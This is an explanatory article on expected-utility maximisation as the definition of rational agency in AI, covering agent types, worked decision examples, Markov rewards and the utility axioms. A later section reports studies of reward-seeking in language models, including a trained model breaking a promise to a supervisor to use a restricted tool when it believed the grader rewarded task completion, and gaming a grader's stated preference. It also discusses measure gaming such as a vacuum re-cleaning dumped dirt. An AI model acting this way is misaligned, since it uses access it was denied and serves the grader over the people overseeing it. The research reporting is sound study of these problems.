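# Expected-utility maximisation as the definition of rational agency in AI

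## What the definition of a rational agent says

In artificial intelligence (AI), a rational agent is a system that picks the available action with the best expected result by some stated standard, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, first published in 1995 and now in its fourth edition (2020). When the standard assigns a number, or utility, to each outcome, the definition becomes the rule of maximising expected utility, which comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total.

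*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig (1995), defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. The definition is deliberately broad and covers people, robots and programs. A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. A software agent's percepts might be keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and its actions might be writing files and sending packets.

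The agent function assigns an action to every percept sequence the agent could receive. It describes only the agent's external behaviour. The agent program is the code that produces this behaviour, and very different programs can produce the same function. In principle a designer could write the function as a table, but the third edition of *Intelligent Agents* estimates that the table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. Russell and Norvig therefore see the practical problem of AI as getting rational behaviour from a fairly small program.

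### The definition and its four dependencies

An agent is rational if, for each possible percept sequence, it selects the action "expected to maximize its performance measure", given the evidence in that sequence and any knowledge the agent started with. The performance measure is the standard someone outside the agent, usually the designer, uses to judge the results of its behaviour. In 1995 Russell and Norvig wrote of an "ideal rational agent". They later dropped the word "ideal", but the definition stayed substantially the same. Lecturers still teach it. For example, Helmert (2026) gives nearly the same definition under the name "perfect rationality" in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Basel.

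What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on four things:

- the performance measure
- the agent's prior knowledge of its environment
- the actions it can perform
- its percepts to date

The textbook's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The machine perceives which square it occupies and whether that square is dirty. Its agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Suppose the measure awards one point per clean square per time step over 1,000 steps, clean squares stay clean, and the machine is given the layout but not the location of the dirt. Then the machine is rational, because no other agent has a higher expected score. If each movement also loses a point, the same machine is no longer rational, because it keeps moving after both squares are clean when it would score higher by stopping. If dirt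 can reappear, stopping permanently is wrong too, and the machine should check the squares occasionally.

Helmert makes the same point with a household robot that skips any room its owner is in. The robot is perfectly rational if it gains a point for each dirty room it cleans and only the robot changes anything in its world. The same program is not perfectly rational if it loses a point for each dirty room at each step and one room gets dirty by itself. Software can therefore be called rational only relative to a performance measure and an environment.

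### Neither omniscience nor success

Russell and Norvig illustrate the limits of the requirement with a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner crushes him. His decision to cross was not irrational, because nothing he had perceived suggested this danger and crossing had a good expected result given his evidence. Radar to detect falling doors, or a steel cage strong enough to repel them, would have made him more successful but not more rational.

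The definition uses expected performance for an engineering reason. A program can work to maximise expected performance, but nobody can build one that always takes the action that turns out best, because that would require knowing outcomes in advance.

The definition does not excuse ignorance that an agent could have avoided. Russell and Norvig give the example of an agent that crosses a road without looking and so has no percept of an approaching truck. They argue that crossing is irrational because it is too risky on the evidence available, and because looking is itself an action that raises expected performance, so a rational agent would have looked first. The definition therefore covers information gathering without an extra clause, as well as learning wherever the agent's initial knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. Their example of a failure to learn is the dung beetle, which fetches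 a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

### The formula, and a worked example

Write *a* for an action, *e* for the agent's evidence (its percepts together with its prior knowledge), *o* for a possible outcome and *U* for the utility function, which gives each outcome a number and serves as the agent's internal counterpart of the performance measure. The expected utility of an action is

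EU(*a* | *e*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*, *e*) × U(*o*)

and the rational choice is the action for which this sum is largest. P(*o* | *a*, *e*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action, in the light of that evidence. It is a degree of belief. As Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, explain, such a probability belongs to whoever assesses it and shifts as information comes in, so it makes little sense to speak of "the" probability of an event. Two agents with different evidence can assign different probabilities to the same event, and both can be rational.

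The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A program defends an office network. An alert leaves it with a probability of 0.15 that an intruder controls one of the machines, or hosts. It can isolate the host, which costs 20 units in lost work whether or not there is an intruder, or it can wait. Waiting costs nothing if the host is clean and 100 if it is compromised. Assume that isolation prevents the whole of the damage. Utilities here are just losses with a minus sign, so the agent wants the smaller expected loss:

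- Isolate: 20
- Wait: 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 0 = 15

The agent waits. If the owner of the network then raises the loss from a breach to 200, the expected loss from waiting becomes 0.15 × 200 = 30. This is more than 20, so the agent isolates the host. Its decision changes because the measure has changed, even though its beliefs about the intruder are the same.

In general, let *p* be the probability of compromise, *C* the cost of isolation and *B* the cost of a breach. Waiting has expected loss *pB* and isolating has loss *C*, so the agent should isolate when *pB* > *C*, that is, when

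*p* > *C* / *B*

The threshold is 20/100 = 0.20 in the first version and 20/200 = 0.10 in the second, and the agent's *p* of 0.15 lies between them. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both numbers would not change the decision. New evidence can also change the decision while the measure stays fixed. If a second alert raised *p* to 0.25, the agent would isolate the host even with a breach scored at 100.

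This example also illustrates the distinction between rationality and success. Over a hundred such alerts, about fifteen of the hosts will be compromised. An agent that waits every time loses about 1,500 units, and one that isolates every time loses 2,000. Waiting is the better policy, but it will still turn out badly about fifteen times. Someone who examined only one of those cases might well conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

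Suppose the agent could first run an inspection, the counterpart of looking before crossing, that always reveals whether there is an intruder before any damage occurs. It would then isolate the host only when there is one, for an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3. Without the inspection, the lowest expected loss is 15, so the inspection is worthwhile if running it adds a loss of less than 12. If the loss from a breach is 200, the lowest expected loss without the inspection is 20, and the limit rises to 17.

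The formula takes the loss from a breach, whether 100 or 200, as an input and cannot determine it. In this example, that number determines which action is rational.

### From reflexes to utilities

The definition concerns an agent's behaviour and leaves its internal workings open. Russell and Norvig describe four kinds of agent program, in increasing order of how much they represent explicitly.

A *simple reflex agent* reacts to the current percept alone, through condition–action rules: if the car in front is braking, brake. This works only when the current percept contains everything relevant, and it can fail badly when it doesn't. Take away the vacuum cleaner's location sensor, and on perceiving a clean square it has no way to tell which direction to go. A fixed rule of "move left" will leave it pushing at the wall forever if it starts in the left-hand square. (Flipping a coin gets it across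 in two steps on average, which is one of the few cases where acting at random helps a lone agent.)

A *model-based reflex agent* keeps an internal record of the parts of the world it cannot currently see. It updates the record using knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do. For example, a driver might remember that a car was in the next lane a moment ago. The agent still chooses its actions by fixed rules.

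*Goal-based agents* also have a description of the situations they should bring about, and they choose actions by working out which will lead to those situations. To decide which way to turn at a junction, the textbook's automated taxi needs to know its destination as well as the state of the road. Goal-based agents are more flexible than reflex agents because the designer can give them a new destination by changing the goal, whereas a reflex agent would need a new set of rules about when to turn.

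A goal only divides outcomes into achieved and not achieved. For example, many routes may reach a destination, but some are faster and some are safer. A *utility-based agent* chooses actions by calculating expected utility directly, so it can trade speed against safety. When it cannot be certain of reaching any of several goals, it can weigh its chance of achieving each one against how much that goal matters.

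Any of the four can be built to learn. A learning agent has a component that modifies the rest of the program in response to feedback. The feedback is based on a fixed standard, which the agent must not be able to adjust to suit its own behaviour.

The list does not rank agents from less to more rational. The two-square vacuum cleaner is a simple reflex agent with no representation of utility, yet it is fully rational in its first environment. Similarly, in the host-isolation case, a program containing only the rule "isolate if the probability exceeds 0.20" acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser as long as the costs stay at 20 and 100. If the cost of a breach rises to 200, a programmer has to rewrite the rule, while a utility-based agent needs only the new figure. Russell and Norvig argue from axioms about preference that every rational agent behaves as if it computed expected utilities,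 which is a weaker claim than that it actually computes them.

### How decision theory entered AI

AI and decision theory developed together in the 1940s and share a founder, John von Neumann, who helped to develop the serial computer and co-wrote the best-known formulation of decision theory. Some early programs for medical diagnosis used explicit probabilities and utilities, but according to Henrion and colleagues, many AI researchers soon lost interest in this approach, partly because they thought it was hopelessly intractable and not expressive enough to represent the structure of human knowledge.

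The complaint about tractability was reasonable. If a patient may have any combination of *n* diseases, there are 2^*n* possible diagnoses. Twenty diseases give more than a million, and each diagnosis needs a prior probability and a probability for every pattern of symptoms. Researchers instead built expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge largely as logical rules and handled uncertainty with improvised schemes such as "certainty factors".

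Decision theory returned to AI in the 1980s for two reasons. Expert systems had moved from toy problems to medicine, business and aerospace, where partial information and attitudes to risk were hard to ignore. Researchers had also developed belief networks and influence diagrams, graphs that record which facts bear on which others. If two facts are irrelevant to each other given what is already known, nobody has to supply a number linking them, so the model needs fewer probabilities. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed these methods and the case for using them across the field. Russell and Norvig credit that paper with specifically suggesting expected-utility maximisation as a basis for AI, but they call a textbook Judea Pearl published the same year probably the biggest single factor in the rapid shift to utility-based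 agents in the 1990s.

The theory came into AI as a normative one. Henrion and colleagues state explicitly that it prescribes choices and does not describe how people actually choose. Psychologists had already shown that people's choices differ from the theory in consistent ways. Henrion and colleagues saw this as a reason to want the theory, just as people's limited capacity for mental arithmetic makes calculators useful.

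### "Agent" in 2025 and 2026

Russell and Norvig intended "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, and applied it even to a clock, whose percept sequence is empty. Current writing usually uses the word much more narrowly, for a product that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, collects examples of how definitions differ. The AI company Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which LLMs direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that an LLM decide the control flow of an application. Bent also quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

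Recent definitions of an agent range from very permissive to strict. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *Further Details*, from the AI Agent Index's survey of commercial systems, requires autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the outside world and versatility, which in practice includes at least three tool calls without human help. The index includes 30 of the 95 candidate systems. Bent's proposed definition requires a lasting effect on the environment, goals pursued through multi-step plans, and a memory of the environment's state that persists between interactions. The two-square vacuum cleaner, which is rational by the textbook definition, fails the last two tests and so is not an agent under Bent's definition.

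Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, call the industry's sense of agency "far more prosaic and watered down" than the scientific one, and suggest that "agentic AI" now mostly names a way of delivering software to businesses. That seems about right as a description of usage. None of these newer definitions requires a system to maximise anything. An LLM product could satisfy all of them and still, given the same evidence and costs, wait at a probability of 0.15 on Monday and isolate the host on Tuesday. An expected-utility maximiser would do that only if the two options were exactly tied.

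## Performance measure, utility, reward and goal

In the host-isolation example, somebody had to choose the loss from a breach and put it into the program. AI researchers have four terms for standards of this kind and often use them interchangeably, although they refer to different things:

- The *performance measure* belongs to the evaluator, who uses it to score what happened in the environment.
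- The *utility function* belongs to the agent, which uses it to compare outcomes when it chooses.
- The *reward function* belongs to the training process. It gives a number at each step, and a learning algorithm uses those numbers to change the agent.
- A *goal* is a condition that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. It does not rank the outcomes on either side of that line.

A single machine's performance measure, utility, reward and goal can all differ, and making them agree takes engineering work. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants clean floors, so the performance measure is cleanliness. The manufacturer cannot see customers' floors, so it trains the software using the weight of dirt in the bag as the reward. In every training house most of the dirt lay along the walls, so the software learned to follow walls, and the robot now acts as if being near walls had utility.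 When the owner presses a button marked "kitchen", the robot's goal is a finished kitchen.

### Measuring the floor or the cleaner

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig put the performance measure outside the agent because some agents could not report how well they had done and others would delude themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and then decide they never wanted it.

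The chapter first proposes measuring a vacuum cleaner's performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A footnote warns that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on a later edition, the machine instead dumps and re-cleans the same dirt repeatedly.

In the two-square world, the choice of performance measure changes which behaviour scores higher. Suppose both squares start dirty and the machine can also empty its bag onto the floor. If it earns a point for each load of dirt it sucks up, cleaning both squares and then stopping earns 2 points in 1,000 steps, while staying on square A and alternately sucking and emptying earns 500. If it instead earns a point per clean square per step, cleaning and stopping earns almost 2,000, while alternately sucking and emptying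 earns about 500, because A is clean half the time and B never is.

If the performance measure is the amount of dirt collected, a cleaning machine that empties its bag onto the floor and collects the same dirt again is rational. This definition of rationality gives grounds for criticising whoever chose the measure, but not the machine.

The textbook advises basing the measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave. The amount of dirt the machine sucks up is good evidence of a clean floor as long as the machine cannot supply the dirt itself, but an agent that maximises this amount has an incentive to find a way to do so. Measuring the floor's condition removes that incentive, though judging how clean a floor is is harder than weighing a bag of dirt. The evaluator must still decide what else matters, such as electricity and noise, and over what period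 to measure. A score based on the first hour, for example, favours machines that start fast and then do little.

### Utilities and goals

The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* notes that an agent that maximises its expected utility is rational by the outside standard, provided that its utility function agrees with the performance measure. This condition matters because a cleaning machine whose utility function counts loads of dirt collected could maximise expected utility without error and still leave the house dirty.

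A utility function can apply to whole histories as well as to end results, which matters when preferences depend on how a result is reached. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines utility on complete trajectories, meaning full sequences of states, observations and actions.

Goals carry much less information. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a goal in classical planning is typically just a yes-or-no test on states of affairs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what such a test leaves out with another world from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a four-by-three grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal, an agent that walks straight into the fire and an agent that waits at the start forever have both failed, and the task description gives no reason to prefer either, although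 most designers would much prefer the one that waits.

### States, rewards and return

Rewards arrive step by step, so defining them requires a model of action over time. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define by six components:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action
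- a probability for each possible starting state
- a reward function *R*, which gives a number for each state and action
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that only the current state and action matter, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following one produces a trajectory *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

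*G* = *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner receives a reward of 1 per clean square per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It starts on A, which is clean, while B is dirty. If it never moves, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves to B and then cleans it, the first two steps contribute 1 and 0.9, and the later steps, when both squares are clean, contribute 2 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 16.2, for a return of 18.1.

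An agent in an MDP sees the true state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it receives only an observation, which may be noisy or incomplete, and has to maintain a belief: a probability for each possible state. At each step it first works out how the state has probably changed since its last action, then uses Bayes's rule to take account of the new observation. The network program is in this position. It believes with probability 0.15 that an intruder controls the host. Suppose that the host's condition does not change and that a second kind of alert goes off for 34% of compromised hosts and 18% of clean ones. When that alert goes off, the new probability is

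(0.15 × 0.34) / (0.15 × 0.34 + 0.85 × 0.18) = 0.051 / 0.204 = 0.25

which is above the threshold of 0.20, so the program isolates the host.

Discounted return is therefore a special kind of utility function on trajectories, one that adds up the discounted rewards from each step. It is convenient because efficient algorithms exist for maximising it. It is much less obvious that everything people want from an agent can be expressed in this form.

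### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why the hypothesis matters so much to the field. If it is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped reinforcement learning.

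Testing whether a reward function can express a task requires a definition of the task that does not already mention reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward function. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. A Markov reward function depends only on the agent's latest step, and they prove that each of these types includes tasks that no such function can express.

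Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a vacuum cleaner with two brushes might alternate between rooms A and B, starting in A. The owner wants the brushes to wear evenly, so the machine should always use one brush in A and the other in B, but either brush can be assigned to either room.

Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the rewards for using brush 1 and brush 2 in room A, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the rewards in room B. Up to a common factor, the four possible policies have these values:

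| Brush in A | Brush in B | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | *a*₁ + γ*b*₂ |
| 2 | 1 | yes | *a*₂ + γ*b*₁ |
| 1 | 1 | no | *a*₁ + γ*b*₁ |
| 2 | 2 | no | *a*₂ + γ*b*₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to *a*₁ + *a*₂ + γ(*b*₁ + *b*₂), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. So no choice of rewards works, whatever the discount factor.

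This case is easy to fix by recording the last brush used in the state and giving a reward of 1 for switching brushes. The problem is that the reward has no memory of earlier steps, and a designer who notices this can often add the needed history to the state.

Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible. Reward functions could express fewer of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, provided the environment is known. Even if a task is expressible in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that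 expresses it in both.

Bowling and colleagues turn the question round and ask what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start with preferences over probability distributions on histories. The four standard axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) guarantee a utility function on whole histories. That is already enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the designer can define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings. For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it amounts to

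*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

where *t* is one step of experience, *A* and *B* are possible continuations, and γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. A step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. The two-brush task breaks this rule, since after brush 1 in room A the owner prefers brush 2 in room B, and after brush 2 the owner prefers brush 1.

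They prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result also covers a designer whose preferences concern things the agent never observes. In that case the designer calculates the reward and passes it to the agent.

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task, starting with tasks that have several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. A weighted sum generally cannot express rules such as "put safety first and use speed only to break ties", "maximise speed as long as the accident rate stays below a limit" or "do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst". Under the last rule, the best next action can depend on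 how much of each reward the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

Attitudes to risk raise a similar difficulty. Someone might prefer a certain 5 units of reward to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expectation, 5.5. Expected-utility theory can represent this preference with a utility function that flattens out, such as the square root, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. In a one-step problem, a designer could use the square roots as rewards. But when rewards accumulate over many steps, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on the total so far. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can give returns that are a curved, order-preserving function of the first reward's returns across all possible trajectories. Such a reward can exist for particular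 environments, such as a tree-shaped one where the agent never revisits a state, but the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would fail elsewhere.

Their third kind of task concerns what the agent *could* do, as in "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some reward has the right effect, but no single reward has that effect in every environment, except in trivial cases.

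These results depend on the demanding standard that the reward should rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate confirm that if the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy is a fixed rule mapping states to actions, some Markov reward will always make it optimal. They prefer the demanding standard, which seems right for practical purposes, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

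The reward hypothesis is false if it means that Markov rewards can express every goal. If rewards can depend on the whole history, the hypothesis holds for any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms, but almost by construction. Russell and Norvig's definition of rationality is unaffected, because their performance measure scores whole sequences of environment states. Such a measure can be clear even when no Markov reward function matches it.

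### Whether the reward becomes the agent's utility

Researchers disagree about whether a policy trained on a good reward function has that reward as its utility function, partly because reward has two roles. In slides on natural agency, de Font Reaulx separates the demand that reward supply signals for updating the agent from the demand that it be what the agent tries to achieve. A signal could be used to update the agent without being what the agent tries to achieve.

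In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this is the normal case. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which run the policy, measure its reward, and adjust the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not represent reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

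In a well-known experiment that supports part of this, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. Levine concludes that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their effective utility, especially when deployment differs from training. Developing a theory that could predict what they do adopt is, in Levine's view, an important open problem.

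The opposing argument is that training could select for agents that pursue reward directly. Training favours policies that get high reward, and pursuing reward works in almost any training environment, whereas running to the right works only where the coin is on the right. Policy-gradient training does not rule this out, since the network can learn to plan how to get reward. The possibility is more realistic for language models because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce a tendency to seek reward or satisfy graders from the start.

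Until recently, the evidence on whether models pursue the grader's approval or the intended task was largely anecdotal, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduced a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set swaps the two preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies indicates which authority the model follows. The team instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model may take a grader's preference stated in its prompt as a sign that it is being tested.

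They applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The model also shifted towards the grader in trivial matters of coding style. The average effect there grew over the run, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

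This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more (in the behavioural sense) about what it thinks the grader wants. The late version's 9% resembles Turner's test, since the model mostly gave up the task when it believed that the grader valued honesty more. The comparison is imperfect because the documents also made honesty more salient, which Højmark and colleagues suspect lowered promise-breaking in both conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, gives a more direct example. A user asked for a random odd number, stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, this example was hand-picked and comes from a training checkpoint.

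None of this shows that the reward function has become the model's utility function. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the situation, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Moreover, such a model pursues its own guess about the reward, which can be wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI described how a model can correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

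The measurement also does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. These two utility functions lead to the same actions while a grader is watching and has power over the model, but may lead to very different actions otherwise.

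## The axioms behind expected utility

A designer could rank actions by their worst possible outcome or their most likely one instead of by expected utility. Defining a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility therefore requires an argument for averaging utility over the possible outcomes.

One argument for maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run, as it did over the hundred alerts in the host-isolation example. If an agent takes the same gamble many times and the results are independent, its average result will very probably be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* raises several objections. People face many decisions only once or a few times. Successive results may also depend on each other, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. A business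 that cannot survive its first breach does not benefit from a good average over a hundred alerts.

The other main argument applies even to a single choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent ranks its options as if it were calculating their expected utilities. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

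### The theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and [*p*: *A*, 1 − *p*: *B*] stands for a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, and the prize in a lottery may be another lottery. The agent cares only about the overall probability of each final outcome, however many stages the lottery has. Write *A* ≽ *B* if the agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *A* ~ *B* if it is indifferent between them. The axioms are:

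- *Completeness*: for any *A* and *B*, either *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*.
- *Continuity*: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, there is a probability *p* such that *B* ~ [*p*: *A*, 1 − *p*: *C*].
- *Independence*: for any *C* and any *p* greater than 0, *A* ≽ *B* if and only if [*p*: *A*, 1 − *p*: *C*] ≽ [*p*: *B*, 1 − *p*: *C*].

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that for any lotteries *L* and *M*

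*L* ≽ *M* if and only if EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*)

where EU is the average of *u* weighted by the lottery's probabilities. The function is unique except that one can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant.

Completeness and transitivity give only a ranking of outcomes, which is not enough to calculate expected utilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and someone prefers staying dry without an umbrella to staying dry with one, and prefers either to getting wet. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility with the first set (5 against 4), but leaving it at home does with the second (4.4 against 4).

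The other two axioms supply the missing information by restricting preferences between gambles. Independence means that when two lotteries share a component, the agent compares them only by the parts that differ. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for a modest gain. The many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out.

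These two axioms also exclude the worst-case rule. Suppose an agent prefers no loss to an outage and an outage to a breach, and ranks every lottery by its worst possible outcome. Any gamble between no loss and a breach is then as bad as a certain breach if the chance of a breach is above zero, and as good as no loss otherwise. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as an outage, so the agent violates continuity. It also violates independence, because it prefers no loss to an outage but becomes indifferent between them when the same small chance of a breach is added to both.

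### How the proof works

The proof builds the utility function out of the agent's own preferences:

1. Put the outcomes in order, which completeness and transitivity make possible. Call the best one *b* and the worst one *w*, and set *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0. (If the agent is indifferent between *b* and *w*, every outcome gets the same utility and the proof is finished.)
2. For each outcome *o*, find the probability *q* at which the agent is indifferent between *o* for certain and the lottery [*q*: *b*, 1 − *q*: *w*]. Continuity guarantees that there is one. There is only one, because independence implies that the agent always prefers a larger chance of *b*. Set *u*(*o*) = *q*.
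3. Take any lottery, giving *o*₁ with probability *p*₁, *o*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on. Replace each outcome with its matching lottery over *b* and *w*. By independence, the agent is indifferent between the old lottery and the new one.
4. The new lottery can end only in *b* or *w*. Its total probability of ending in *b* is *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …, which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
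5. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of *b*, it ranks all lotteries by this number.

In the host-isolation example, the best outcome is no loss, the worst is a breach, and isolating the host causes an outage. If the agent is indifferent between a certain outage and a lottery with an 80% chance of no loss and a 20% chance of a breach, the outage has utility 0.8. A half-measure, such as restricting the host's connections, might lead to an outage with probability 0.5, no loss with probability 0.3 and a breach with probability 0.2. Replacing the outage with its equivalent lottery adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the chance of no loss, for a total of 0.7. The agent therefore prefers isolating the host, at 0.8, to the half-measure. If the probability of compromise is 0.15, waiting has utility 0.85, so the agent prefers it to both.

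These utilities are the losses from the original example on a different scale. Dividing the losses of 0, 20 and 100 by 100 and subtracting each result from 1 gives utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. If the owner raises the loss from a breach to 200, the divisor becomes 200 and the utility of an outage rises to 0.9, so the owner would now accept the gamble in place of an outage only if the chance of no loss were at least 90%. The formula's input therefore corresponds to a preference that a designer can ask the owner about.

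The converse, that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. Mixing the same *C* into two lotteries multiplies both expected utilities by *p* and adds (1 − *p*)*u*(*C*) to each. Their order stays the same, so independence holds. The other axioms follow from ordinary facts about numbers.

The values 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes were arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale. The preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. In this example, going from a breach to an outage is four times as large an improvement as going from an outage to no loss. The preferences do not determine how much the agent cares overall, so two owners could have the same preferences over every lottery even if one regards a breach as ruin and the other as a nuisance. The theorem therefore gives no basis for adding one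 agent's utilities to another's.

### Savage: probabilities from preferences

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in a casino, but a program responding to an alert usually has to rely on its own degrees of belief. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

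Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Waiting, for example, assigns "no loss" to the state in which the host is clean and "breach" to the state in which it is compromised. The agent's preferences between bets show which events it considers more likely. If it would rather win a prize when the host is compromised than the same prize when a coin lands heads, it thinks compromise is more likely than heads. Finer comparisons give numerical probabilities. An agent that is indifferent between betting on compromise and betting on drawing a red ball from a well-mixed urn of 100 balls, 15 of them red, assigns compromise a probability of 0.15.

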